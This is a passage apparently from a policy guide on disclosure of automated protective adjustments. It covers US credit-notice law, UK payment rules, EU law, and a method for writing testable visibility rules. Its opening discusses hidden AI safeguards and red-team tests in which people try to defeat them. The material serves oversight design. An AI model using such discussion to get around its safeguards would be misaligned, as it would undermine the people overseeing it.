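| All notice to the person | The tests above, proof that cheaper measures fail, and an auditor's count of the innocent people affected | Every few months, with someone outside the company deciding |

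For the tests, a company could hire people to try to defeat the safeguard, tell half of them whenever it detects an attempt, and compare how often each group succeeds. The company should compare a hidden safeguard with a visible one broad enough to be equally strong, because Anthropic faced that choice. If the visible version flags twice as many harmless requests but only slightly weakens the answers to them, the company should choose the visible version. If the visible version would make the service useless to thousands of doctors, the case for hiding the safeguard is stronger.

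"Cheaper measures" include charging for attempts, verifying customers and closing the accounts of people who keep trying. A company that benefits commercially from a hidden safeguard shouldn't be the only judge of whether they would work. Anthropic had a commercial interest in slowing its competitors, even if its safety concerns were sincere.

Secrecy should also end when the reason for it ends. Anthropic's main reason was that a robust visible safeguard takes time to build. That might have justified a few weeks of secrecy with an auditor's oversight, but the original policy had no end date. Anthropic announced a visible replacement a day after launch, accepting more false positives, so the secrecy was evidently not essential.

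Tipping-off laws differ on whether the need for silence can end. Britain's offence depends on whether a disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation, so the reason for silence can expire. The American ban on telling customers about a report has no end date, even if the suspicion turns out to be baseless. A sensible default for an AI company would be to notify people after 90 days unless an outside reviewer approves an extension for a particular case or safeguard. The reviewer should ask for new evidence each time, because adversaries may have worked out the safeguard by then, and only innocent users would still be unaware of it.

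## Meeting the legal duties to give notice

Tipping-off laws forbid banks from telling customers about certain suspicions, but other laws require companies to tell people what their systems have done. Each of these notice laws covers a particular kind of decision, such as a cut in credit or a restriction on someone's posts, and none covers protective adjustments in general. Two adjustments that do equal harm can therefore be subject to very different notice requirements.

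### A credit limit cut from $8,000 to $3,000

Suppose an American bank's model cuts a customer's card limit from $8,000 to $3,000 because it predicts that she has become more likely to default. She owes $2,000 on the card and has never paid late.

Banks usually estimate their expected loss on a customer by multiplying three numbers: the chance that she will default, the amount she will owe if she does, and the share of that amount the bank won't recover. The limit affects the second number, because people in financial trouble often use up their spare credit before they stop paying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank expects a defaulting customer to use half of her spare credit first, and expects to lose 90 percent of what she then owes:

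| Situation | Chance of default | Debt at default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning signs, $8,000 limit | 2% | $5,000 | $90 |
| After the warning signs, $8,000 limit | 6% | $5,000 | $270 |
| After the warning signs, $3,000 limit | 6% | $2,500 | $135 |

The cut halves the bank's expected loss. It doesn't make her less likely to default, and it could make default more likely if she was relying on the card for emergencies.

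Since she has always paid on time, the warning probably came from something else, such as growing balances on her other cards or a weaker economy. Cuts like hers are common. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights impact of credit card line decreases on consumers* (2022) describes a study of over five million credit records by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer lending regulator. The median cut was 75 percent. Cuts were four times as common among people who had recently fallen behind on a card, but 67 percent of the people whose limits were cut had not recently fallen behind.

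A cut can also make a customer look riskier. This customer was using 25 percent of her limit and is now using 67 percent, which tends to lower a credit score. In the CFPB's *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers*, median scores fell by 1 to 12 points among people with no recent card delinquency. The lower score might lead another lender's model to cut her limit too.

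Large banks lowered the limits on about 1.5 percent of their card accounts in the last quarter of 2025, including cuts that customers requested, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Large Bank Consumer Credit Card Balances*. Card companies can lower a limit without the customer's consent. The CFPB's *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025) reports that cuts have generally become more common since late 2022 for people with middling or low credit scores. The CFPB's *Credit Card Line Decreases* notes that credit can disappear "sometimes without warning or subsequent explanation", although US law requires an explanation in many of these cases.

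### When a cut requires a notice

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, at first to stop lenders from discriminating against women. Since 1976 the Act has also entitled people to reasons when a lender takes "adverse action" against them. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, which apply whether a clerk, a fixed formula or an AI model made the decision.

Under the definition published by the CFPB, adverse action includes an unfavourable change in the terms of an account, unless the change affects all or nearly all of a class of accounts. There are several exceptions, which the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, helps to explain:

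| What the bank does | Does Regulation B require a notice? |
|---|---|
| Cuts one customer's limit because her balances elsewhere have grown | Yes |
| Cuts the limit because of a late payment that she has since made up | Generally yes |
| Cuts the limit while payments on that card are overdue | No |
| Cuts the limit because she has stopped using the card | No |
| Cuts the limits of all or nearly all accounts in a class | No |
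| Declines a purchase that would exceed the limit | No |
| Declines a purchase because it suspects fraud | No |

The bank therefore owes the customer in the example a notice about the cut. It owes her nothing extra if a shop's terminal declines her card before the notice arrives.

Some lenders have argued that the Act protects only people who are applying for credit, not existing customers, and a few district courts have agreed. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2022) rejected this argument because it would let a lender approve someone and then change the terms without explanation. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this opinion as withdrawn in May 2025. A bank would still be unwise to rely on the district courts, because Regulation B itself covers anyone who has received credit and sets a deadline for notices about existing accounts. According to the law firm Cooley's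 *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the latest amendments, which took effect on 21 July 2026, mainly concern discrimination claims, the discouraging of applicants and special lending programmes, not these notices.

### The deadline and the reasons

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the bank to notify the customer within 30 days after the cut, and mailing a letter on the last day is enough. The letter has to describe the action and either give the specific reasons or explain her right to ask for them. If it only explains that right, she has 60 days to ask, and the bank then has 30 days to answer. She could therefore wait two months for the reasons even if she asks as soon as she gets the letter.

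Under a separate rule, Regulation Z, the bank can't charge her a fee or a penalty interest rate solely for exceeding the new limit until 45 days after telling her about that limit, but it can still decline her card.

The rules on reasons are much stricter than the deadline. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the bank must give reasons that reflect the factors it actually used, and it can't leave out a main one. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. It has to name a factor, such as the age of her car, even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear. However, it doesn't have to explain how the factor counted against her. *Comment for 1002.9* gives the example of "length of residence", which would leave her to guess whether she had moved too recently. It also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

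The commentary suggests one way for a lender that uses a points system to choose which reasons to give: compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for other applicants, and report the factors where she falls furthest short. For a limit cut, the bank might compare a customer with those whose limits it left alone. Suppose she gets 20 points for her balances on other cards, where they average 55, and 30 for recent credit applications, where they average 40. Her shortfalls are 35 and 10, so the bank would report the balances first.

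This is harder with a machine-learning model, in which the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Two reasonable methods may then rank the reasons differently. In a circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI couldn't pick reasons from its sample form if those reasons weren't accurate. It withdrew that circular in May 2025 too, along with an earlier one on complex algorithms. The official comments still require accurate reasons, so a bank must be able to work out why its model cut a limit.

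The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice if the bank relied on a credit report. It must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the customer that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the bank used a credit score, the notice must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. Those factors don't count as the reasons Regulation B requires, because they explain her score and not the bank's decision. The Act sets no fixed deadline for this notice. If two people share the card, Regulation B requires notice to only one of them, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) advises sending each person a separate notice about their own credit score to protect their privacy.

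These notices should help the customer correct a mistake, and the need to give reasons may discourage a bank from discriminating. They do less to help her avoid a declined card. To do that, a bank could text her on the day it cuts her limit and put the reasons in the letter.

### Delayed payments and closed accounts in Britain

British law sets a much shorter deadline when a bank delays a payment because of possible fraud, such as when someone posing as a builder may have tricked a customer into sending him money. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets the customer's bank hold the payment while it makes enquiries, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. The rules cover sterling payments within the UK that the customer has authorised and started.

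If the bank receives the payment order on a Monday, with no public holidays that week, it has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds for delaying the payment and to tell the customer why it has done so and what it needs from her. It then has until the end of Friday to finish its enquiries. The bank also has to cover any charges or interest she owes because of the delay, even if it never makes the payment.

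This notice is useful because the customer may be able to tell the bank whether the builder is genuine, and she can still save her money if he isn't. The bank doesn't have to give the notice if that would be illegal, as it might be under the tipping-off rules. The regulations don't require the bank to tell the builder anything, so an honest builder may have to ask his customer why he hasn't been paid.

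HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) requires banks to give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account held under an open-ended contract made on or after 28 April 2026. The bank must give reasons detailed enough for the customer to understand the decision, and explain how to complain. Customers with older contracts get only two months' notice, and these rules don't require the bank to give them reasons. Most customers presumably still have older contracts in December 2026.

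Even under new contracts, a bank doesn't have to give notice if it reasonably suspects that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime, or if it can't complete the identity checks that money-laundering law requires. If a customer harasses its staff, the bank can close the account without waiting 90 days but still has to give reasons. Losing an account is much worse than most protective adjustments, but separate exceptions for the waiting period and for the notice itself would also work for milder ones.

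### Hidden posts and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers an adjustment that people can easily miss. A social network's software may classify a post as breaking the rules and show it to fewer people, while the person who posted it sees it in the usual place and assumes that nobody was interested.

Article 17 of the Act requires companies that host users' content to give a "statement of reasons" when they restrict a post because they consider it illegal or against their terms. Removing a post, demoting it in a feed and hiding it from search all count as restrictions. The same duty applies when a company suspends payments, services or accounts on those grounds. The company must send the statement by the time the restriction starts. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, and the law or term that the user allegedly broke. The company must also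 disclose whether it used automated tools and explain how the user can challenge the decision.

An Amsterdam court applied these rules in July 2024. X had made Danny Mekić's account harder to find after its automated checks flagged a post about a proposed European law on child abuse material. Mekić won because X had not given him the reasons the Act requires. Mekić, a technology researcher, knew to check whether other people could find him, but most users wouldn't think to do that.

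The duty doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content posted in large volumes, such as spam, or when the company has no contact details for the user. It also depends on why the company demoted the post. If the software ranks a post lower only because it predicts few people will enjoy it, the company doesn't owe the author a statement, though the effect on the author may be the same.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

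The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated decisions in any industry. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person ask for human review, give their side and contest the result.

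A large cut in a credit limit may well qualify. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 use a very similar example, in which a card company reduces someone's limit because of how other people in the same area shop. Dimming a screen clearly wouldn't qualify, and neither would a decision in which an employee seriously reviewed the model's advice. But a lender can't avoid the rule just by buying its scores from another company. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

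The company must give people information about these decisions when it collects their data and again when they ask, and it normally has a month to answer a request. Both times, it must provide meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. The GDPR doesn't expressly require it to notify people when it makes a particular decision.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful" requires, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it reached that result. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected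 to understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result.

From such an explanation, the customer with the $3,000 limit might learn that the model would not have changed her limit if she had owed $4,000 less on other cards. She would learn less from "balances on other cards", which may be all that an American bank has to provide.

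Dun & Bradstreet argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court held that a company can't refuse outright on that ground. The company must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and can order the company to disclose it to the person.

### Who gets information under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets out separate duties to different people for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud:

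1. **Deployers.** These are the organisations that use an AI system in their work, such as a bank that buys a credit model. The company that supplies the model must give them instructions covering its accuracy, its limits and how to supervise it.
2. **Affected people.** A deployer that uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is doing so.
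3. **People who ask.** Someone whom such a decision significantly harms can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The second duty applies even if a person makes the final decision, so it closes a gap in the GDPR. But it requires the bank to disclose only that it uses the system, and a standing notice could probably do that. A customer might read the notice when opening an account and still not know two years later that the bank had cut her limit.

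Most of these duties are not yet in force. Those for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its start date is less clear. But the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so it probably has little effect until the rest of the high-risk rules apply.

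Even in 2028, someone who wears an AI-controlled insulin pump may get little from the Act. The duties to affected people cover a list of uses that includes credit and employment but not medical devices as such. The instructions go to deployers, which the Act defines to exclude people who use a system in their private lives. The wearer will have to rely on medical device law.

### What patients must learn about AI

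US device law relies mainly on labelling. A device sold directly to the public must come with directions for safe use that an ordinary person can follow. For prescription devices, including insulin pumps, the general rules focus on information for clinicians, though regulators can also require instructions for patients. This results in a standing notice in a manual, and the general rules don't require a message when a device changes a dose. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance recommending that labels disclose the use of AI and explain how it works, but such guidance isn't binding.

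Some states require medical practices to tell patients about their use of AI. Since January 2025, California clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so in the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. Since September 2025, Texas practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to tell their patients. Another Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires AI systems used in treatment to be disclosed no later than the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

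These laws require providers to tell patients that AI is involved, but not what it did. A patient in Texas might learn that her clinic uses AI to read scans, but not that the software moved her scan down the queue because it looked less urgent. If a conventional formula did the same thing, the clinic might not have to tell her anything.

### The duties side by side

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who gets the information | When | Content | Main exceptions |
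|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Unfavourable change to a customer's credit | The customer | Within 30 days afterwards | The change, with reasons or the right to ask for them | Current default, inactivity, changes to a whole class |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Adverse action that relies on a credit report | Each person whose report the lender used | No fixed deadline | Source of the report, any score used, right to dispute | Decisions using only the lender's own records |
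| UK payment rules | Delay because of suspected fraud | The payer | By the end of the next business day | The delay, the reasons, what the bank needs | Notice would be unlawful |
| UK closure rules | Bank ends a contract made since 28 April 2026 | The account holder | 90 days before | Detailed reasons, how to complain | Suspected serious crime, failed identity checks |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Restriction for illegal content or a breach of terms | The user | By the start of the restriction | Facts, grounds, use of automation, how to challenge it | Deceptive high-volume commercial content |
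| GDPR (EU) | Fully automated decision with significant effects | The person concerned | At data collection, and on request | The logic and likely consequences | Others' rights, weighed case by case |
| AI Act (EU) | High-risk AI used in decisions about people | The affected person | From December 2027 | That AI is in use, with an explanation on request | Fraud detection, AI in medical devices |
| California health law | AI-written message about a patient's health | The patient | In the message | That AI wrote it, how to reach a person | Review by a licensed professional |
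| Texas health laws | AI used in diagnosis or treatment | The patient | By the start of treatment, under the 2026 law | That AI is in use | Later notice in an emergency |

More serious decisions don't always have earlier notice deadlines. A British bank must tell a customer about a delayed payment of £200 by the next business day, while an American bank may take a month to tell a customer that she has lost $5,000 of credit. One reason is that only the British bank needs an answer from its customer.

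### Adjustments outside these rules

Most routine adjustments by automated systems require no notice under any of these laws. An iPhone that pauses charging, a thermostat that shifts by three degrees and a pump that holds back a dose aren't cutting credit, restricting posts or making the kind of decision that the GDPR covers. Reliability standards may require disclosure of purely technical changes, such as a data centre's switch to batteries, to grid operators but not to the public.

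The relevant rules in the GDPR and the AI Act's right to an explanation apply to decisions that have a significant effect, so small, frequent adjustments are especially likely to fall outside them. A customer might argue that a thousand small changes amount to one decision, but she would need a record of them, and these laws don't clearly entitle her to one.

These duties are harder to apply to chatbots. When a company passes one message to a more cautious model, the effect on the user is usually too small to trigger a duty to give notice under the GDPR. The AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, but not which model is answering. A lawyer might argue that moving someone to a weaker model for breaking the terms is a partial suspension of service under the Digital Services Act. That would depend on whether the chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is unclear.

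General consumer law fills some of the gaps, since it bans companies from misleading customers by leaving out important facts. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million in France because it hadn't told iPhone owners that updates could slow down their phones. The authorities brought that case without a specific law about batteries or algorithms. But a standing notice might have been enough to avoid the case, and the payment came three years after the first slowdown.

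Some exceptions also leave out people who would benefit from a notice. If a woman keeps a spare card in a drawer for emergencies and her bank cuts the limit because she never uses it, Regulation B doesn't require the bank to tell her. She may not find out until her car breaks down far from home. A text on the day of the cut would give her time to make other arrangements and cost the bank almost nothing.

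## Writing a visibility rule

Because the notice laws leave out most protective adjustments, the provider usually has to write its own visibility rule, a testable statement of which adjustments it shows, to whom, when and with what content. It can do this in six steps:

1. List every adjustment the system can make.
2. Score each one.
3. Choose the audience, form and timing.
4. Write the notice.
5. Limit the interruptions.
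6. Decide who can grant exceptions and when they end.

### List every adjustment

Adjustments are easiest to miss when someone else's component makes them. Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features* describes several programmes that can change the temperature on a single thermostat. Rush Hour Rewards, which the company Renew Home runs with Google and the household's utility, typically shifts the temperature by up to 4°F for three or four hours when electricity demand is high. Nest Renew makes smaller shifts when electricity is cheaper or cleaner. "Eco when away" changes the temperature when nobody seems to be home, and Seasonal Savings changes the scheduled temperatures by up to 2°F over three weeks.

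If a provider let two thermostat programmes, Rush Hour Rewards and Seasonal Savings, run together, the target temperature could end up 6°F above the household's own setting, even though each programme had stayed within its limit. Someone who came home to a warm room might not know which programme to switch off. The provider should therefore keep one list of adjustments for the whole thermostat, not one for each programme.

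Each entry should record who runs the software, what it can change, by how much and what triggers the change. Developers of a machine-learning system can list the settings it controls and the limits on each, even though they can't list every change it will make. They can check the list by searching a month of logs for changes that match no entry.

Suppliers may not want to explain how their components work. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2023, addresses this through licensing terms. Federal departments must receive every released version of a supplier's software, and the government keeps the right to test it and to let outsiders review it. A small company has less bargaining power than a government. If its supplier refuses to explain a component, the company should assume that the component can make the largest change the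 hardware allows.

### Score each one

Canada also has a working scoring system, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about the risks of an automated decision system, including how long its decisions last and whether they are reversible. The answers add up to at most 169 points, and the percentage scored places the project at one of four impact levels, from little to very high. Under the 2023 directive, the lowest level required no notice, the next required a notice in plain language, and the top two also required published documentation about the system.

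A total score can hide a serious problem. Questions about impact account for only 52 of the tool's 169 points, so a system that scored all 52 and nothing elsewhere would get 31 percent, which counts as "moderate". Such a system is unlikely, and a total makes more sense for the whole projects that the tool rates. For a single adjustment, separate scores are better, because a total could make a thermostat lockout look minor just because it is short and saves the customer money.

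The tool also has departments choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which answer is correct. A visibility rule should do the opposite, as ERCOT does with data centres whose settings it doesn't know. Otherwise, a provider could lower its scores by not asking its suppliers for information.

For a thermostat, the scores might look like this:

| Feature | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
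| Size | Under 1°F | 1°F to 4°F | Over 4°F |
| Reversibility | Household can cancel at the thermostat | Household has to call or use a website | Household can't cancel |
| Duration | Under 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Over 4 hours |
| Beneficiary | Mostly the household | Household and others | Mostly others |
| Use of the news | Nothing to do | Useful later | Useful now |
| Cumulative effect | Rare, and fully reversed afterwards | Frequent, but fully reversed | Each change adds to the last |

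A high score for size, reversibility or duration calls for a message, and the usefulness of the news determines how soon to send it. The beneficiary matters mainly for what the message says and who sets the thresholds. People should know who gains, and a utility that profits from every event shouldn't set the thresholds alone. The rule also needs a separate limit on cumulative effect.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar list to decide when an AI agent should ask for approval before acting. It includes reversibility and cost, but also novelty and the agent's confidence about what the user wants. Novelty is worth adding to a visibility rule because it was part of what made Xcel's lockout so surprising.

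### Choose the audience, form and timing

Notice of a thermostat change should reach everyone in the house, including guests and tenants who have no account with the utility. A message on the thermostat's screen reaches the people in the room, and a text reaches someone at work who has left a dog at home. The utility's call-centre staff should be able to see the same record as the customer, or they will waste time looking for a fault.

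An advance notice has to leave people enough time to act on it. Two hours is enough to close the blinds or arrange for an elderly relative to go somewhere cooler. Within that limit, a considerate provider would avoid interrupting people in the middle of a task. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes research by Iqbal and Bailey which found that holding notifications until a break in a task could reduce frustration and improve reaction time. A monthly summary can wait for such a break, but a message about a payment needs to arrive immediately if a shop is waiting for the money.

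### Write the notice

An event notice should cover what changed, why, for how long, and how to reverse or contest it. For a large thermostat change, it might read:

> From 5 to 8 p.m. today, we will set your thermostat to 79°F, which is 5°F above your usual setting. A power line is out and the grid is short of power. You can cancel for today by replying CANCEL or pressing Cancel on the thermostat.

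If the household can't cancel, the last sentence should give a phone number and explain that the utility will release the thermostat for anyone at risk from the heat. An appeal has to be decided within hours to help during a three-hour event.

The notice should also mention any drawback of reversing the adjustment. According to Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings*, a household that turns Seasonal Savings off can't rejoin until the next season it is available. Someone who only wants a cooler bedroom tonight should learn this before turning it off, and should see that they can change the temperature without leaving the program.

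"For today" matters in the example because people forget to switch protections back on. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes truck drivers who turn off their automatic emergency braking when cars cut in front of them, and sometimes fail to turn it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that pauses the system for a set time, after which the braking resumes and a signal confirms that it is back on. He uses "intervenability" to mean that people can temporarily change what an automated system does without shutting it down or reconfiguring it. He also wants the start and end of each intervention to be clear to everyone it affects, and the effects to be easy to undo.

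Herrmann derived these requirements from earlier design principles and examples, and he acknowledges that no empirical studies support them yet. Still, an override that ends by itself seems a sensible default for most protective adjustments, because people can cancel an adjustment today without giving up the protection permanently.

### Limit the interruptions

The alarm limits for process plants are far too high for a household, so a provider has to choose its own. Research on AI agents that interrupt people with questions suggests what a limit can do. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to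 73 percent, while the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their task score.

The researchers measured this cost by giving each question a score for readability, *r*, out of 20, and a score for value, *v*, out of 10:

cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

An easy question (*r* = 16) has an effort score of 1.3 if only the user can answer it (*v* = 9) and 2.1 if the user has already answered it (*v* = 1). When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions, their judgement of which took more effort matched this measure 75 percent of the time, excluding ties. A provider could score its notices in much the same way before deciding which to cut.

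The study tested questions rather than notices, and simulated users don't get annoyed, but it still shows two useful things about limits. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that the company's policy required, and a visibility rule similarly needs to exempt urgent safety notices. They also found that a limit doesn't ensure that agents ask the right questions. When the agents checked each question against a record of what the user had already told them, the burden fell by another 13 percent with little loss in performance.

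Once an agent in the study had used up its questions, it went ahead without asking. A provider shouldn't do the same. If a utility has reached its limit of, say, four texts a month and wants to raise a home's temperature by another 5°F, it should make a smaller adjustment or choose another home. Otherwise, the households with the most large adjustments would be the first to stop hearing about them.

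### Decide who can grant exceptions

A utility can't give two hours' notice of a sudden line failure. The rule should therefore allow a named official, such as the head of customer operations, to shorten the notice for that event only. Households should still get the message when the adjustment starts. No one whose bonus depends on power savings should have this authority.

More serious exceptions need more senior approval. Canada's 2023 directive similarly required a department's deputy head to approve whole systems at the third level and the Treasury Board to approve those at the fourth. A provider that wants an exception because notice would help someone evade a safeguard also needs the evidence and the outside reviewer described earlier.

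Herrmann distinguishes between intervening in a system and reconfiguring it. If drivers pause the brakes at every motorway entrance, someone should change the settings. Similarly, if the utility grants the same exception three times in a summer, it should rewrite the rule or stop making the adjustment. Canada requires departments to review their impact assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change, which is a good policy for visibility rules too.

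### A thermostat programme with 60 adjustments

Suppose a utility's programme makes 60 adjustments to a home's thermostat between June and August, none lasting more than four hours except for some small changes to the schedule. The rule assigns them like this:

| Adjustment | Number | What the household gets |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1°F | 40 | A monthly summary |
| 1°F to 4°F, and the household can cancel at the thermostat | 17 | A message on the thermostat's display while it lasts |
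| Over 4°F, or the household can't cancel | 3 | A text and a display message two hours before, with the reason |

The household gets three texts and three summaries over the summer instead of 60 messages. The log lists all 60 adjustments for anyone who wants to check.

The middle group is the most debatable. The California Energy Commission's *2022 Joint Appendix JA5 Requirements of OCST* (2022), a specification for smart thermostats, sets a default increase of 4°F in the temperature setting when the grid is strained on a hot day. Under the visibility rule, the household would learn of the change only from the display. That is probably enough for most people, because someone who feels hot will usually go to the thermostat, where they can cancel it. It may not be enough for a person with dementia whose daughter lives elsewhere, so the utility should let any household choose to get texts about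 smaller changes and add a relative's phone number.

### Catch small changes that add up

Together, the 40 small adjustments could still have a large effect. Google's Seasonal Savings changes the temperature by a fraction of a degree a day, which typically adds up to about 2°F. Google asks the household to opt in, shows an icon while the feature is active, puts a gold ring around each changed temperature in the history, and sends a message at the end. A provider that considered only the size of each change would do none of this.

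Suppose that 14 of the 40 adjustments raise the evening schedule by 0.3°F each and that none of these changes ends by itself. The rule can prevent them from slipping through by applying the same thresholds to the total difference from the household's own setting:

| Change to the schedule | Size | Total difference | What the household gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3°F | 0.3°F | Monthly summary |
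| 3rd | 0.3°F | 0.9°F | Monthly summary |
| 4th | 0.3°F | 1.2°F | Display message |
| 13th | 0.3°F | 3.9°F | Display message |
| 14th | 0.3°F | 4.2°F | Text two hours before |

The rule has to measure the difference from the last temperature a person chose. If the software treats each change as the household's new preference because nobody objected, the difference will always be 0.3°F and the rule will never trigger a message.

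This method misses recurring temporary changes. Suppose each of the other 26 small adjustments raises the temperature by 0.9°F for three hours, then restores it. The difference never exceeds 0.9°F, but each adjustment adds 2.7 degree-hours (size multiplied by duration), for a total of about 70 over the summer. A single 5°F event lasting three hours adds 15. The rule could display a message once the small adjustments in a month exceed 20 degree-hours, which would happen at the eighth adjustment that month.

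Degree-hours are a crude measure of discomfort, because many people wouldn't notice a 0.9°F change however often it happened. The same method works better for money, since 20 cuts of $250 to a credit limit leave a customer with the same limit as one cut of $5,000.

A provider can also avoid a threshold, deliberately or not, by splitting one adjustment into several. If it raises the temperature by 3°F at five o'clock and another 3°F at six, each step is small enough to show only on the display, but the total of 6°F requires a text. The total-difference rule covers this case, but not an eight-hour event that the utility records as two four-hour events ten minutes apart. The rule should therefore count adjustments as one if they have the same cause and start within 12 hours of each other.

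### A held card payment

Now suppose that a customer buys a $600 sofa online, and her bank's software holds the payment because it looks unusual. The bank can follow the same steps, but size matters much less. Even if the payment were $6, the shop would be waiting for it, and the customer may be the only person who can quickly confirm that she made it. If she didn't make it, she needs to block her card. The news is useful immediately in both cases, so there should be no minimum amount and no waiting for a monthly summary. The bank's rule might be:

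1. Within one minute of holding a card payment, the bank sends a text to the person named on the card.
2. The text contains the amount, the shop's name, the time when the hold ends and how to confirm or reject the payment.
3. The text leaves out what made the payment look suspicious.
4. If the person doesn't reply within 24 hours, the bank cancels the payment and sends another text.
5. If the phone number on file changed in the past week, the bank also contacts the person through an older phone number or email address.

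The third sentence is there because a thief may see the text message. The fifth covers a thief who has persuaded the bank to change the phone number. The bank's compliance officer could withhold a message when the law forbids sending it, but that exception should end when the ban does.

The bank should limit unnecessary holds rather than set a monthly limit on these texts, since the customer needs every text. If she confirms two held payments in 90 days, for example, someone should check whether the software's estimate of her usual spending is wrong.

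### A reduced insulin dose

An insulin pump reduces its background dose from 0.8 to 0.3 units an hour for 40 minutes because the wearer's glucose is falling, which withholds about a third of a unit. The adjustment is small and brief, and it benefits the wearer. A message about it would give her nothing useful to do, and it might lead her to take extra insulin to reverse the adjustment, which could cause the low glucose that the adjustment is meant to prevent.

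A rule for the pump might be:

1. The pump records each reduction in its log within five minutes.
2. The home screen shows when the pump is reducing or suspending insulin.
3. If the pump has suspended insulin for 15 minutes and still forecasts glucose below 70 mg/dL, it sounds an alarm and shows how long the suspension has lasted.
4. If the pump holds back more than 20 percent of the usual overnight dose on five nights in a week, the weekly summary mentions this first.

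The numbers are only illustrative, and doctors would need to set the real ones. A child's parents should get the alarm too. The fourth sentence applies a total-effect threshold to the pump.

The three cases lead to different notices mainly because people can do different things with the news:

| | Thermostat raised by 3°F | Card payment held | Insulin reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person can do | Cancel it if the room gets too warm | Confirm the payment or block the card | Usually nothing |
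| Risk of acting on the news | Less power saved | A thief may try to confirm the payment | A dangerous low |
| Who benefits | Mostly the grid | Customer and bank | Wearer |
| Notice | Display | Text within a minute | Screen and log, with an alarm if danger remains |

Of the three adjustments, the insulin dose is the most serious for the person's health, yet it leads to the fewest messages. A provider that ranked adjustments only by potential harm would wrongly give it the highest priority for messages.

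### Write sentences that someone can test

Many policies contain a sentence like "Users are informed where appropriate." This wording doesn't specify who must inform them, of what, or by when, so no one can ever show that the provider has broken the rule. Canada's 2023 directive has the same weakness in places, such as its requirement that departments tell people about their options for challenging a decision "where appropriate".

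Engineers have long had to deal with this problem when they write specifications. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from an international association of systems engineers, advises writers to make the responsible party the subject of the sentence, state the conditions and use measurable values. It warns against vague words such as "appropriate", "significant" and "reasonable", and against escape clauses such as "where possible". A better version of the policy would be:

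> At least two hours before raising a home's target temperature by more than 4°F, the utility must text each phone number registered for that home.

Anyone with the list of adjustments and the list of texts can check this. INCOSE also recommends putting one idea in each sentence, so the content of the text and the exceptions should go in separate sentences. It advises against absolutes too, and no phone network delivers every message, so the utility could require at least 99 percent of these texts to arrive on time each month.

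California's thermostat specification has a good example of a testable right. It requires that occupants be able to change settings "at any time, including during price events". A tester can simulate an event, turn the dial and see whether the temperature changes.

Testing is harder when an AI model has to give the notice in conversation. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) studied whether models say they are AI when a user asks. They argue for building this disclosure into the model because companies that add the model to their products can leave out an on-screen label, and a phone call has no screen. They specified which questions should trigger disclosure and what counts as a clear answer, then tested six models in text with 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of background instructions.

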